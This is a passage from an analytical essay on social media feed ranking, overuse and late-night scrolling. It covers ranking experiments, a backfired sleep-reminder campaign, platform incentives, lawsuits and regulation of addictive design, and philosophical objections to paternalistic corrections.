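The table shows the change in daily minutes of active use on each platform, followed by the effects on reported experiences and well-being, measured in standard deviations. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 per cent level.

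| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | Experiences | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Bridging, less toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Added news | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068* | −0.016 |

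Participants spent about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and just under 2 on Reddit, so an extra 0.48 minutes on X is an increase of about 16 per cent. If X already ranked posts to maximise time on the site, no other ranking should have increased it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always face a trade-off between good social effects and their own business.

The headline figures for all five rankings together are −0.37 minutes for Facebook, +0.32 for X and −0.20 for Reddit. These need some caution, because the appendix gives almost identical figures for the two bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five rows above gives the same directions, at −0.29, +0.13 and −0.12, but the gain on X is less than half as large, and one of the five rankings clearly reduced use there.

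The main aim was to reduce affective polarization, or dislike of the other party's supporters relative to one's own. Polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. An earlier experiment that changed people's feeds for seven days, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), found an effect of about 2 degrees. Polarization is mainly an externality, so reducing it may be an excellent reason to change a feed, but the reduction is not evidence that the change corrected an internality.

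Users' own experiences became slightly worse. The researchers asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that news is often depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that inserted posts may have displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. If so, these two rankings made users' own experiences slightly worse, and only the externality, meaning their benefit to other people, could justify them.

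The effect on well-being was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. This rules out a large effect of these rankings as delivered, but participants had little exposure to them. The extension worked on computers but not phones, and participants spent less than ten minutes a day on the three platforms on their computers. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, fewer than the headline sample suggests, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

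Facebook had found much the same in 2018, after it changed its ranking to promote "meaningful social interactions". The company surveyed 100,000 people and compared those with the new ranking to a group kept on the old ranking for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, although another comparison found 0.5 per cent more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the platform.

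The deactivation experiments make such results less surprising, because they suggest that even a perfectly designed feed could fail to show a benefit in an ordinary trial. Leaving Facebook for five extra weeks improved emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations. If a better ranking achieved a quarter of that, a simple comparison would need about 70,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

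Narrower questions are easier to answer. Staff at the workshop said that a platform can reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers but can do little to change general well-being. An average can also hide larger effects on a few people. For example, an average change of 1 per cent across all users might be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them. For internalities, this suggests asking heavy late-night users about their sleep instead of asking everyone about their happiness.

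### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

One trial tried to reduce late-night use and backfired. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it promoted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of its users.

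Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group that received reminders, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later, while the effect on total use faded after about six weeks. The trial measured only use, not how participants slept or whether they were glad of the extra videos.

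Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender system learned from the campaign. In their account, it happened in five steps:

1. Before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected too little evidence to correct the mistake.
2. The campaign added a fixed bonus to the score of each reminder. Suppose a video needed a score of 0.50 to enter a user's feed and the reminder scored 0.46. A bonus of 0.05 would bring it to 0.51, and she would see it.
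3. Some users watched the reminder with interest, and the system recorded this in the same way as any other viewing.
4. The system revised its estimate of their tastes. If similar videos now scored 0.52, they would enter the feed without any bonus.
5. The feed suited these users better than before, so they stayed longer. This continued after the campaign because the system kept what it had learned.

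The platform meant the clip to send people to bed, but the ranking model had no information about that purpose. It treated watching a sleep reminder to the end as a sign that the viewer liked that kind of video.

The evidence that the campaign raised late-night use is strong. Luo and colleagues found no change among people who never opened the app during those hours, or in the viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not affect. The evidence for the learning mechanism is more indirect, because they could not observe the system revising its estimates. They found that recommendations shifted towards categories that fans of celebrity videos also tend to watch, such as games and anime, and away from books and news. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, across nearly all categories. If the clips had simply worked as advertisements for celebrity content, that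 increase should have been concentrated in related categories.

Some details fit the explanation less well. The bonus applied only until a user had received one reminder, and only about 18 per cent of the campaign group received any. The estimates imply that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, which is a large effect for one short clip. The share of celebrity videos in the feed also rose less than the share of games. People who stay up later may simply watch more games and anime, in which case the new mix would be partly a result of the extra viewing. Luo and colleagues also expected recommendations to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern but are too imprecise to confirm it.

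Even if learning explains only part of the effect, a ranking correction that works by adding new items has the same weakness. A platform that mixes calming videos into a midnight feed will collect data on which calming videos keep people watching. It could exclude reactions to those videos from the ranking model's training data, or check after a few months whether the system has undone the correction. User-set limits, such as those in the 2020 experiment, are less vulnerable because they work outside the ranking.

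### What short tests miss

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. A test that short can overstate or understate how much use a company will lose by departing from engagement. If YouTube had judged its demotion of tabloid-style videos after three weeks, it would have seen only a loss. In Facebook's 2018 test of a nearly chronological feed, time spent was down 3 per cent after ten days, but in the trial two years later it was down 20 per cent over three months. The two tests were not identical, but use was still falling when the first one ended.

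The delay arises because people change how long they stay faster than they change how often they visit. Suppose clickbait makes each visit 0.5 per cent longer at once but reduces the number of visits by a further 0.1 per cent every month. Total time is up by 0.4 per cent after one month, unchanged after five and down by about 1.9 per cent after two years, so a team relying on a two-week test would approve the clickbait.

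Stray and colleagues suggest that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Even three months may be too short for some changes, and a platform can't wait that long for every decision. To find the weights that maximise long-term retention, it would need many large, long experiments. Data from ordinary use are easier to collect, but users who see different posts also differ in other ways, which makes the effect of the posts hard to isolate. Cunningham and colleagues report no agreed way to find the weights.

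Staff may also prefer quick results. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, said in an interview with Hendrix (*Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, 2024) that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept a loss in their current metrics for a benefit two years away.

### Why people keep coming back

Longer tests measure retention better, but retention is only a proxy for welfare, though there are fairly good reasons to rely on it. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Measuring retention can also help a company detect some tricks that raise engagement, as Facebook's clickbait result suggests, and the company can measure it for every user without a survey.

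But people also come back out of habit. When the 2020 screen-time experiment paid people to reduce their use, about 34 per cent of the reduction lasted through the three weeks after the payments stopped, and about 21 per cent through the next three. Habit should also work in the other direction, so a feed that raises use for a while can leave it higher afterwards even if it offers nothing people value more.

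The sleep reminders may be an example. In the weekly data, late-night use was 13.8 per cent higher during the campaign. Applying the same two percentages gives an increase of about 4.7 per cent in the next three weeks and 3 per cent in the three after that. Luo and colleagues found increases of between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent over the following eight weeks. The comparison is rough, because the studies covered different countries and apps, and one week is less time to form a habit than three. Still, habit could account for a good part of what looks like lasting satisfaction with a better feed. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main explanation because it would not change the mix of videos as they observed, but habit and satisfaction could both contribute.

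In one of the prosocial rankings, people whose feeds challenged political stereotypes spent 0.36 minutes a day longer on X but reported worse experiences overall. The experience index also covers Facebook and Reddit, where they spent less time, so this doesn't prove that the extra time on X was bad. It does show that a platform's usage figures could improve during a change that its users, on balance, liked less.

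A platform could test for this by having people use each of two feeds for several months and then asking them to choose one for the next month. If most of them choose the feed they visited more, its higher retention probably reflects value. If most choose the other one, the extra visits were a habit that the platform had counted as a benefit.

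## Who should make the correction

Whether platforms, users or governments should make the correction depends on what each knows, stands to gain and can change. A platform could run that comparison of two feeds at any time, but it would have little reason to act on the result if doing so reduced visits. Users have the most to gain from a better feed but cannot rebuild the ranking themselves. A government can force a whole industry to change, but it knows almost nothing about what any one person planned at noon.

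### Limits that users set themselves

Users know their own plans better than anyone, and they get the whole benefit of keeping them. But they can do little more than set time limits, pick a different feed where the platform offers one, or install an outside tool such as one sec. Self-set limits reduced use in the 2020 screen-time experiment, but those participants had a better tool than most phone owners have. Allcott and colleagues point out that Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing mostly let people override a limit immediately. Few people use these built-in tools, partly because they are buried in settings menus.

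If people can't lift a limit, it will sometimes stop them from doing something they have good reason to do, and they may then abandon the tool. But a limit that lifts with one tap hardly restrains anyone. Requiring a delay before the limit lifts is a possible compromise, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song are studying with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, using data from the original experiment. That experiment randomly assigned participants who could set limits to different versions of the app. Some could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all.

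The late-night viewer with a β of 0.6 helps to explain why waiting might work. If she can extend her limit with a tap, she watches for another hour, as before. If she has to wait 20 minutes, she discounts the pleasure as well as the tiredness, so she judges the hour as she did at noon and goes to bed. On a night when the hour would bring 9 units of pleasure against the usual 8 of tiredness, perhaps because her sister has just posted the first pictures of a new baby, she values it at 0.6 × (9 − 8) = 0.6 and waits. A limit she could not lift would have left her 1 unit worse off that night.

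This reasoning assumes that temptation fades within minutes. If a user thinks of the whole evening as "now", pleasure 20 minutes away is as tempting as immediate pleasure, and the delay is only a nuisance. Comparing the two-, five- and 20-minute versions should show how quickly temptation fades. As of June 2026, the results were still forthcoming, and Allcott and colleagues called the right amount of friction an open question.

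### People who do not look for help

A limit is worth paying for only if you expect to overuse something. In the linear model used for the soda tax, the loss from overuse grows with the square of the temptation, so someone who foresees a share f of her temptation expects only f² of her actual loss. Participants in the 2020 experiment foresaw about three-quarters of theirs, which the model implies led them to expect about 56 per cent of their loss. Someone who foresees half would pay only a quarter of what the protection is worth to her, and someone who foresees none would pay nothing.

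Lessons about autoplay and infinite scroll might raise f, and Allcott and colleagues recommend such lessons for adults. They expect commitment tools to be less useful for adolescents, who may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them.

Prompting seems to matter more than the tool, since most people in the experiment set a limit once a survey had walked them through it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require platforms to prompt users regularly, or to start everyone with a limit that they can adjust or turn off. A default limit would reach people who never look for one, but also the 42 per cent who wanted no change in their phone use. It would inconvenience them little if they could easily remove it.

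### Asking people to choose again

In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) tested a prompt of this kind on more than 3,000 American Facebook users over five weeks. At the start, the news pages people followed were on average more partisan and less reliable than the mix they said they wanted. They had built their lists largely from friends' suggestions and cues on the platform, and seldom revised them. Most had not searched for the pages they followed.

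About a week later, one random group saw a list of popular news outlets and could follow or unfollow any of them with a single click, and 71 per cent changed at least one page. Another group received information about how reliable various outlets were, but no list, and this had no detectable effect. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if people had already been choosing their pages carefully. When a third group received both the list and the information, the average reliability of their pages rose.

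Every group that saw the list ended up closer to its stated ideal. The changes were still present four weeks later, and these users reported more trust in and satisfaction with the news they saw on Facebook. Among people who let the researchers track their browsing, following a page through the list more than doubled the chance of visiting it in the next month.

People might have picked respectable outlets because researchers were watching. To check this, Braghieri and colleagues had another group withdraw the researchers' permission to see their pages before revising them, then asked the group at the end of the study for permission to collect the records. The results were similar to those of the group that faced the same choices under observation.

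Braghieri and colleagues describe the narrower gap between the pages people say they want and the pages they follow as a reduction in internalities. This is partly right, because a page someone followed years ago on a friend's suggestion still fills her feed, and she may never have considered that effect. But the benchmark is what people say they want, which has the weaknesses described earlier, and the researchers chose the outlets on the list. The prompt also didn't address time spent, so a user could follow better newspapers and still read them late into the night.

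Users can make the correction themselves by choosing a recommender system in a calm moment, and that one choice shapes weeks of later feeds without further effort. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes making such choices routine by requiring platforms to offer several recommender systems, at least one of them designed for long-term value to users. But platforms would still design the menu and could make the most profitable option the easiest to pick.

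### What a platform earns from compulsion

Platforms can change a ranking for everyone overnight and test it on random groups of users. Whether they want to use this power to reduce an internality depends on how they make money.

In the two-selves model, a visit with no moreishness lasts 10 items and is worth 10 units to the user. Raising p to 0.9 lengthens the visit to 19 items and cuts its worth to her to 1 unit. Suppose the platform earns a fixed amount per item from advertising and, if it charges for access, can charge her as much as the visit is worth to her. Its income per visit, in the same units, is then as follows.

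| Source of income | Income at p = 0 | Income at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee only | 10 | 1 |
| Fee, plus ads worth 0.5 per item | 15 | 10.5 |
| Fee, plus ads worth 1.5 per item | 25 | 29.5 |
| Ads only, worth 1.5 per item | 15 | 28.5 |

Each unwanted item brings in one more item's worth of advertising but lowers the fee the platform can charge the user by 1, the value she places on the time it takes. A platform that charges for access therefore prefers the moreish feed only when advertisers will pay more for her time than she would. A platform funded only by advertising prefers that feed at any advertising rate, as long as she keeps coming back.

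A fee protects only users who know what they are buying. If a user believes p is 0 when it is 0.9, she will pay 10 for either feed, so even a little advertising income makes the moreish one more profitable.

Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim reach a similar conclusion about fees in *Addictive Platforms* (2023). In their model, a platform can make its service more addictive, which reduces the benefit of joining but makes each additional minute harder to resist. The ability to charge users can lead the platform to make its service less addictive. Daron Acemoglu, Daniel Huttenlocher and colleagues also compare advertising with subscription in a 2024 working paper, but the main danger in their model is that targeted ads mislead naive users about the products on sale, which would remain a problem even if nobody stayed online too long.

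### Whether competition helps

Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute blame weak competition for engagement ranking. Network effects lock users in, so a dominant platform can neglect them and design its feed around what advertisers will pay for. With more rivals, they argue, platforms would have to give users what they want. They consider TikTok an awkward case for this view, since it broke into the market after 2020 and its competitors responded by copying its feed. They reply that TikTok also depended on advertising, so it competed to predict engagement better.

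Ichihashi and Kim show how competition between platforms can harm users. Suppose someone has two free hours each evening and one video service to spend them on. The service gets both hours as long as she opens it, so it gains nothing from being more addictive and has some reason to be good. If a second service arrives, each can take time from the other by becoming more addictive. Both do so, and she spends the same two hours on worse services. In their model, this happens when attention is scarce. If she has time to spare, a single service also gains by lengthening her visits, so a rival need not make things worse.

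The disagreement is mostly about which decision the rivals compete for. More competition should help if they compete for a monthly subscription or a considered choice of app, but it may well hurt if they compete for the next five minutes of someone who is already scrolling. This favours letting outside companies rank a platform's posts, one of the remedies Cooper and Arnao list. A user could pick a ranking provider once, when she wasn't scrolling, and pay it a flat fee regardless of how long she scrolled.

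Companies that sell phones are in a better position to make the correction than companies that sell advertisements. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and a limit built into the phone covers every app, so late-night use cannot move from Instagram to TikTok. Google also makes a phone operating system, but it owns YouTube, which earns money from advertisements.

### Private paternalism

Firms sometimes correct their customers' or employees' mistakes without being asked. Many American employers, for example, enrol new workers in a pension plan automatically. The economist David Laibson calls this private paternalism. In a 2018 lecture, he used the idea to address why few people pay for commitment devices, even though there should be a large market for them if present bias is common.

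Laibson argues that people can choose well without knowing about their own biases or what corrects them. A worker who doesn't realise that she will put off saving has no reason to pay for a device that makes her save. But she can see which company's workers seem to do better, and take a job there. A company that helps its workers save can therefore attract staff, even if none of them would have asked for the help.

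Facebook's clickbait experiment offers some hope that feed platforms have a reason to make the correction themselves. Users who saw more clickbait eventually became less active, even without knowing what the company had changed, so a platform focused on the long term could have profited by showing them less of it.

But Laibson's mechanism depends on people noticing who is better off. They can notice differences in pension balances, which run to thousands of dollars, whereas the average effect of leaving Facebook on mood was too small to see in one's friends. Users must also be free to switch, and a student whose whole year group is on Instagram is not. Private paternalism is therefore most likely to address harms that put people off the product. It offers less protection against harms that users blame on something else, such as losing sleep and blaming a job.

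### Taxes on advertising and on engagement

A soda tax works because shops raise the price of soda. A free app has no price to raise, so a tax on the platform changes what users do only if it leads the platform to change the service.

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed in 2024 that the United States should take half of each company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. In the example above, a 50 per cent tax reduces the value of ads from 1.5 to 0.75 per item. A platform that also charges a fee then earns 17.5 from the feed with no moreishness and 15.25 from the moreish one, so it switches to the better feed. A platform with no fee earns 7.5 and 14.25, and keeps the moreish feed because the tax halves its income from both. An advertising tax helps users mainly by making subscriptions relatively more profitable, but some people who now use a service free would then have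 to pay or leave.

In *Ranking for engagement*, the economist Fabrizio Germano and his co-authors propose an "engagement tax" on social interactions such as likes and shares. In their model, a platform that gives these interactions more weight in its ranking gets more engagement but also spreads more misinformation and increases polarization. The tax makes it less profitable to weight them heavily. As evidence, they argue from Italian and American surveys that Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which put more weight on some kinds of engagement, contributed to ideological extremism and dislike of political opponents.

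The harms in this model are externalities, and the tax might not suit an internality at all. A person can scroll until two in the morning without liking anything. If the tax made likes and shares expensive, a platform might rank by viewing time instead, which could increase late-night use. A tax on hours beyond a daily threshold would suit an internality better because it would make the end of a long session unprofitable, but it would tax woodworking lessons as heavily as gossip.

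### Damages for addictive design

American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, therefore focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, awarded her $3 million, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News, in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), reports that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too.

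Thousands of similar cases are pending. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second of two teenagers at the end of October, just as the next Los Angeles trial was starting, which left Snap as the only defendant.

If a company expects to pay for the harm its features do, liability works somewhat like a corrective tax on those features. A thousand verdicts the size of K.G.M.'s would cost $6 billion. But damages compensate for harm even if the user had taken it into account. This matters less for a child, who can hardly have weighed the risk, than for a 40-year-old. A verdict also gives designers little guidance. Without an estimate of each feature's effects, a cautious company might remove one that people like and keep a worse one that no plaintiff has mentioned.

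The largest settlement so far includes product rules as well as money. On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with attorneys general from nearly every state, ending a federal trial. The judge approved the terms within hours, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. According to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 in the participating states get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. These users can also choose a feed without personalisation. Meta (2026) adds that teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Private messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block.

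Under its teen safety settlement, Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and another $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Rossini (2026) notes in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the whole sum is roughly 1 per cent of the revenue Meta expects over the period. The payments are a weak tax both because they are small and because they do not rise when teenagers spend longer on the apps. They therefore give Meta no reason to shorten visits, and only the settlement's design terms can make visits shorter.

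The night block comes fairly close to targeting an internality, because midnight is when people's choices tend to differ from their plans. The two-hour limit targets time spent, so it treats two hours of a cousin's photographs the same as two hours of provocation, and it replaces the teenager's own plan with the parent's judgement. Still, a limit on use can indirectly improve the service. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, restricting how long people can use a platform may reduce its addictiveness, because the platform has less reason to be hard to put down when it cannot gain more minutes. Meta, for example, gains nothing by making the feed more compulsive for a teenager who already reaches two hours.

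Critics quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) object that the terms do not restrict infinite scroll and require too much of parents. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so outside researchers may never learn whether the limits worked.

Under the clause about rivals, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if YouTube and TikTok join. The clause addresses a real problem. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". The company has an obvious interest in binding its competitors, but in the 2020 experiment about half the time that limits removed went to other apps. This is the strongest argument for state action, because a platform that restrains itself alone may lose users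 to the others and leave those users no better off. A common rule removes much of that risk.

A New Mexico judge went further in a separate case and ordered Meta to limit minors to 90 hours a month, according to the local news site Stocktonia. That is about three hours a day, a higher limit than the settlement's default.

### The European case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the concern as users slipping into "autopilot mode", which corresponds to a high p in the two-selves model.

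On 6 November the Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time about the ranking itself. The more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the "For You" feed recommends. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the Commission accuses TikTok of assessing this risk inadequately and doing too little to reduce it. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials said they knew of no regulator that had taken such action against an engagement-based recommender before.

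The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual revenue.

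This measure comes closest to requiring a departure from engagement. It also targets the alleged mechanism, which is that the system treats watching as a sign of wanting. It is less certain that the harm is an internality. Someone who is grieving may watch sad videos because they help, and the Commission's case rests on risk to mental health rather than on evidence of what users failed to consider. Dropping viewing time entirely would probably go too far, since it is still a good guide to what users want when content is not very moreish.

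### Bans on features and age limits

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which became law in 2024, bans platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to users under 18 unless a parent consents. The state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the ban takes effect 180 days after the rules become final. Allcott and colleagues see an advantage in laws like this, which restrict a feature that may worsen self-control problems without restricting access to the platform.

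However, the restriction covers good rankings as well as bad ones, and the chronological feeds that Meta tested on adults in 2020 contained more posts from untrustworthy sources. KGI would instead require platforms to give minors a ranking designed for their long-term benefit by default, and to use a non-personalised feed only when they know too little to design one. That would target the internality better, but it relies on the platform to define the benefit. KGI therefore also wants platforms to keep some users out of design changes for at least 12 months, publish the results and submit them to an independent audit.

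Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep younger users from holding accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Under the formula for bans, the policy helps only if the harm users overlook in an hour of use is more than half of what the keenest user would pay for their first hour. The estimates for adults fall well short, at $1.09 against about $2.85. Under-16s may overlook far more harm than adults do, but nobody has measured this, and Allcott and colleagues say it is unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use.

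The collective trap may be the better argument for an age limit. If a 14-year-old uses Instagram mainly because her classmates do, the amount she would pay for it overstates what she would lose if they all left together. The American pledge "Wait Until 8th" is a voluntary version of the same remedy, in which parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed.

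## Objections from paternalism and the replies

Parents who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge restrict only their own children. A platform or government that corrects a feed acts on strangers, most of them adults, so it needs a better reason than a parent does. Even if it measured the internality perfectly, it might still have no right to correct it.

In *Paternalism and Psychology*, Glaeser (2006) uses a standard definition of paternalism as interfering with people against their will on the ground that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. Demoting a clip to protect the stranger it mocks is therefore not paternalistic. Neither is a time limit that users set for themselves, because tools for self-control, as Glaeser points out, add to people's choices.

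### From a label to a lock

Most of the objections get stronger as the interference increases. *Little Brother Is Watching You*, by the economists Rizzo and Whitman, describes a scale that runs from nudging through pushing and shoving to controlling. The scale comes from the work they criticise, by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who place a policy on it by how hard it is for a person to choose otherwise. A similar scale for feeds has four steps.

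| Step | Example | What a user must do to watch anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | A label gives the length of a gossip compilation | Nothing |
| Changing a default | Autoplay starts switched off | Change a setting once |
| Demoting | Gossip loses points in the ranking after midnight | Scroll further or search |
| Removing | The platform deletes the clips or locks the app | Go elsewhere |

Demotions vary widely on this scale. If a user looks at 40 of the 1,700 or so posts that X gathers for her timeline, moving a clip from tenth place to thirtieth only makes her scroll a little further to see it. Moving it to three-hundredth place nearly removes it, because she won't scroll that far and could search for it only if she knew it existed.

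Rizzo and Whitman object that a scale of burdens leaves out who imposes the burden and how. A user may hide gossip from herself, a platform may hide it from her, or a law may require the platform to hide it. The gossip could be three taps away in each case, but she chose to put it there only in the first.

### What a designer would have to know

In the 1930s and 1940s, Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge that markets use. A planner may know the average cost of production in an industry, but each factory owner knows her own costs, partly in ways she couldn't put into words. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, turn this argument against the correction of internalities. Applied to a feed, it has three premises:

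1. To improve on a user's choices, a designer must know what she would choose without error, how large her errors are and what she already does about them.
2. Much of this knowledge is particular to her, and some of it she could not explain.
3. The designer has only general findings about biases and averages across many people.

The designer therefore has no good reason to expect to do better than she does.

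The user's own countermeasures are especially hard to see. Rizzo and Whitman describe a dieter who allows herself dessert at weekends. An observer who sees the dessert may think she has broken her plan when she is following it. A platform could make the same mistake about a user who avoids short videos all week and watches three hours of them on Friday.

Biases can also offset each other, so that correcting one makes matters worse. The late-night viewer, with a β of 0.6, can have 6 units of pleasure now in exchange for 8 units of tiredness tomorrow. If she wrongly expects 12 units of tiredness, she discounts them to 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, which is more than 6, so she goes to bed as planned. If someone tells her the true figure, she discounts it to 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and stays up.

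People's biases also differ in direction. In a study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29 per cent of people showed present bias about money, but 37 per cent leaned too far towards the future. For food, the figures were 15 and 7 per cent. A correction that assumed present bias would push people who already lean too far towards the future further from what they want. The findings about money may not apply to videos, however, because people reverse their choices about comfort much sooner than their choices about cash.

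Even the existence of an internality can be hard to establish. Rizzo and Whitman cite an experiment in which clear information about fuel costs had no detectable effect on which cars people bought, perhaps because buyers cared more about legroom and acceleration. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, cites another study in which buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the car's price. The two results may be compatible, because information doesn't correct present bias. But a regulator would set very different policies depending on which study they relied on.

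The 2020 screen-time experiment answers part of the objection. Participants kept whatever self-control tricks they already used, so the estimate of $1.09 an hour covers the temptation that remained. The researchers also measured how much time moved to other apps. Rizzo and Whitman worry that outside help weakens self-control over time, and they cite a study in which two weeks of practice improved it even in unrelated tasks. Large later experiments tested the related idea that using self-control temporarily depletes it, and found little or no effect. In the screen-time experiment, use stayed below the control group's after the payments stopped. We would expect the opposite if the payments had weakened people's self-control.

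Hayek's argument was also comparative, as Rizzo and Whitman stress. He claimed that markets do better than planners, not that they are perfect. An uncorrected feed is a poor example of a market in his sense, because a company orders the posts each user sees with models trained on millions of other people. The company therefore needs much of the local knowledge that a corrected feed would need.

The knowledge objection succeeds against a large, uniform correction, which would harm people who barely overuse the service. It also means that removing an option requires stronger evidence, since whoever removes it needs to know what it was worth to everyone who loses it. The objection is weak against corrections that users set for themselves, and only moderately strong against small corrections that a platform tests by experiment and drops if they fail.

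### Deciding for oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may override an adult's will only to protect other people, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Sunstein (2013) argues in *The Storrs Lectures* that evidence of human error puts this position in doubt.

Suppose that Ruth's hour on her phone at midnight harms nobody else. If adults have the final say over such hours, and demoting a clip takes that say away from Ruth, the platform wrongs her even if she sleeps better. The second premise is weak because Ruth can still scroll to the clip or search for it, whereas Mill was writing mainly about compulsion by law and public opinion. Ruth also made a decision at noon, so respect for her decisions doesn't settle which of them the feed should follow.

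Mill's second argument, which doesn't depend on compulsion, is that people develop judgement only by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay against Sunstein's recent proposals, applies this to software that chooses well for people. After ten years of good recommendations, a person would still have every option but would have lost much of her ability to judge between them.

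Mill's concern that people exercise their own judgement counts against a ranking that quietly replaces Ruth's gossip videos with woodworking, but less against corrections in general. A feed that plays the next video before she has decided anything doesn't exercise her judgement either. The concern is a reason to prefer changes that make her choose, such as a pause, a menu or a question about what she wants more of.

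Glaeser also worries that hidden methods are harder to control politically. The public can see the rate of a sin tax and limit it in advance, but attempts to persuade people to change their behaviour are much harder to monitor. Taxes also create opponents, such as smokers who vote against politicians who tax cigarettes. Successful persuasion removes that check by winning people over. Demoting content removes it even more thoroughly, because people don't oppose a demotion they haven't noticed.

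A mild hidden demotion restricts Ruth less than a visible tax of a dollar an hour, because she can undo the demotion by scrolling, whereas the tax takes her money. But the demotion interferes more with her ability to object, since she can vote to abolish a tax but not a demotion she doesn't know about. A demotion strong enough to put a clip out of reach is probably worse than a modest tax, because she loses both the clip and the chance to complain.

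A platform can avoid most of this secrecy. X's published weights already make the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" as visible as a tax rate. They don't show Ruth which posts she missed. A midnight notice that the feed had held back six gossip clips might tempt her to open them, but a list the next morning would give her the same information at a safer time.

### Whose tastes the ranking would serve

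Glaeser accepts that people make mistakes but asks whether officials would make fewer. He argues that errors depend on incentives. A shopper has to drive the car she picks, so she has more reason to choose well than an official choosing for her. A company can mislead a few officials more cheaply than millions of buyers. Voters take less care over a ballot than over a purchase, because one vote rarely decides anything. These problems matter more when people are more prone to error, so Glaeser concludes that evidence of human error may strengthen the case for limited government.

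Glaeser's first comparison is weaker for feeds than for cars. He cites experiments in which people made fewer errors when more money was at stake. Hardly anything depends on whether a viewer watches the next 20-second clip, so by his reasoning we should expect her to choose it carelessly. The hours add up, but she never makes a single decision about all of them.

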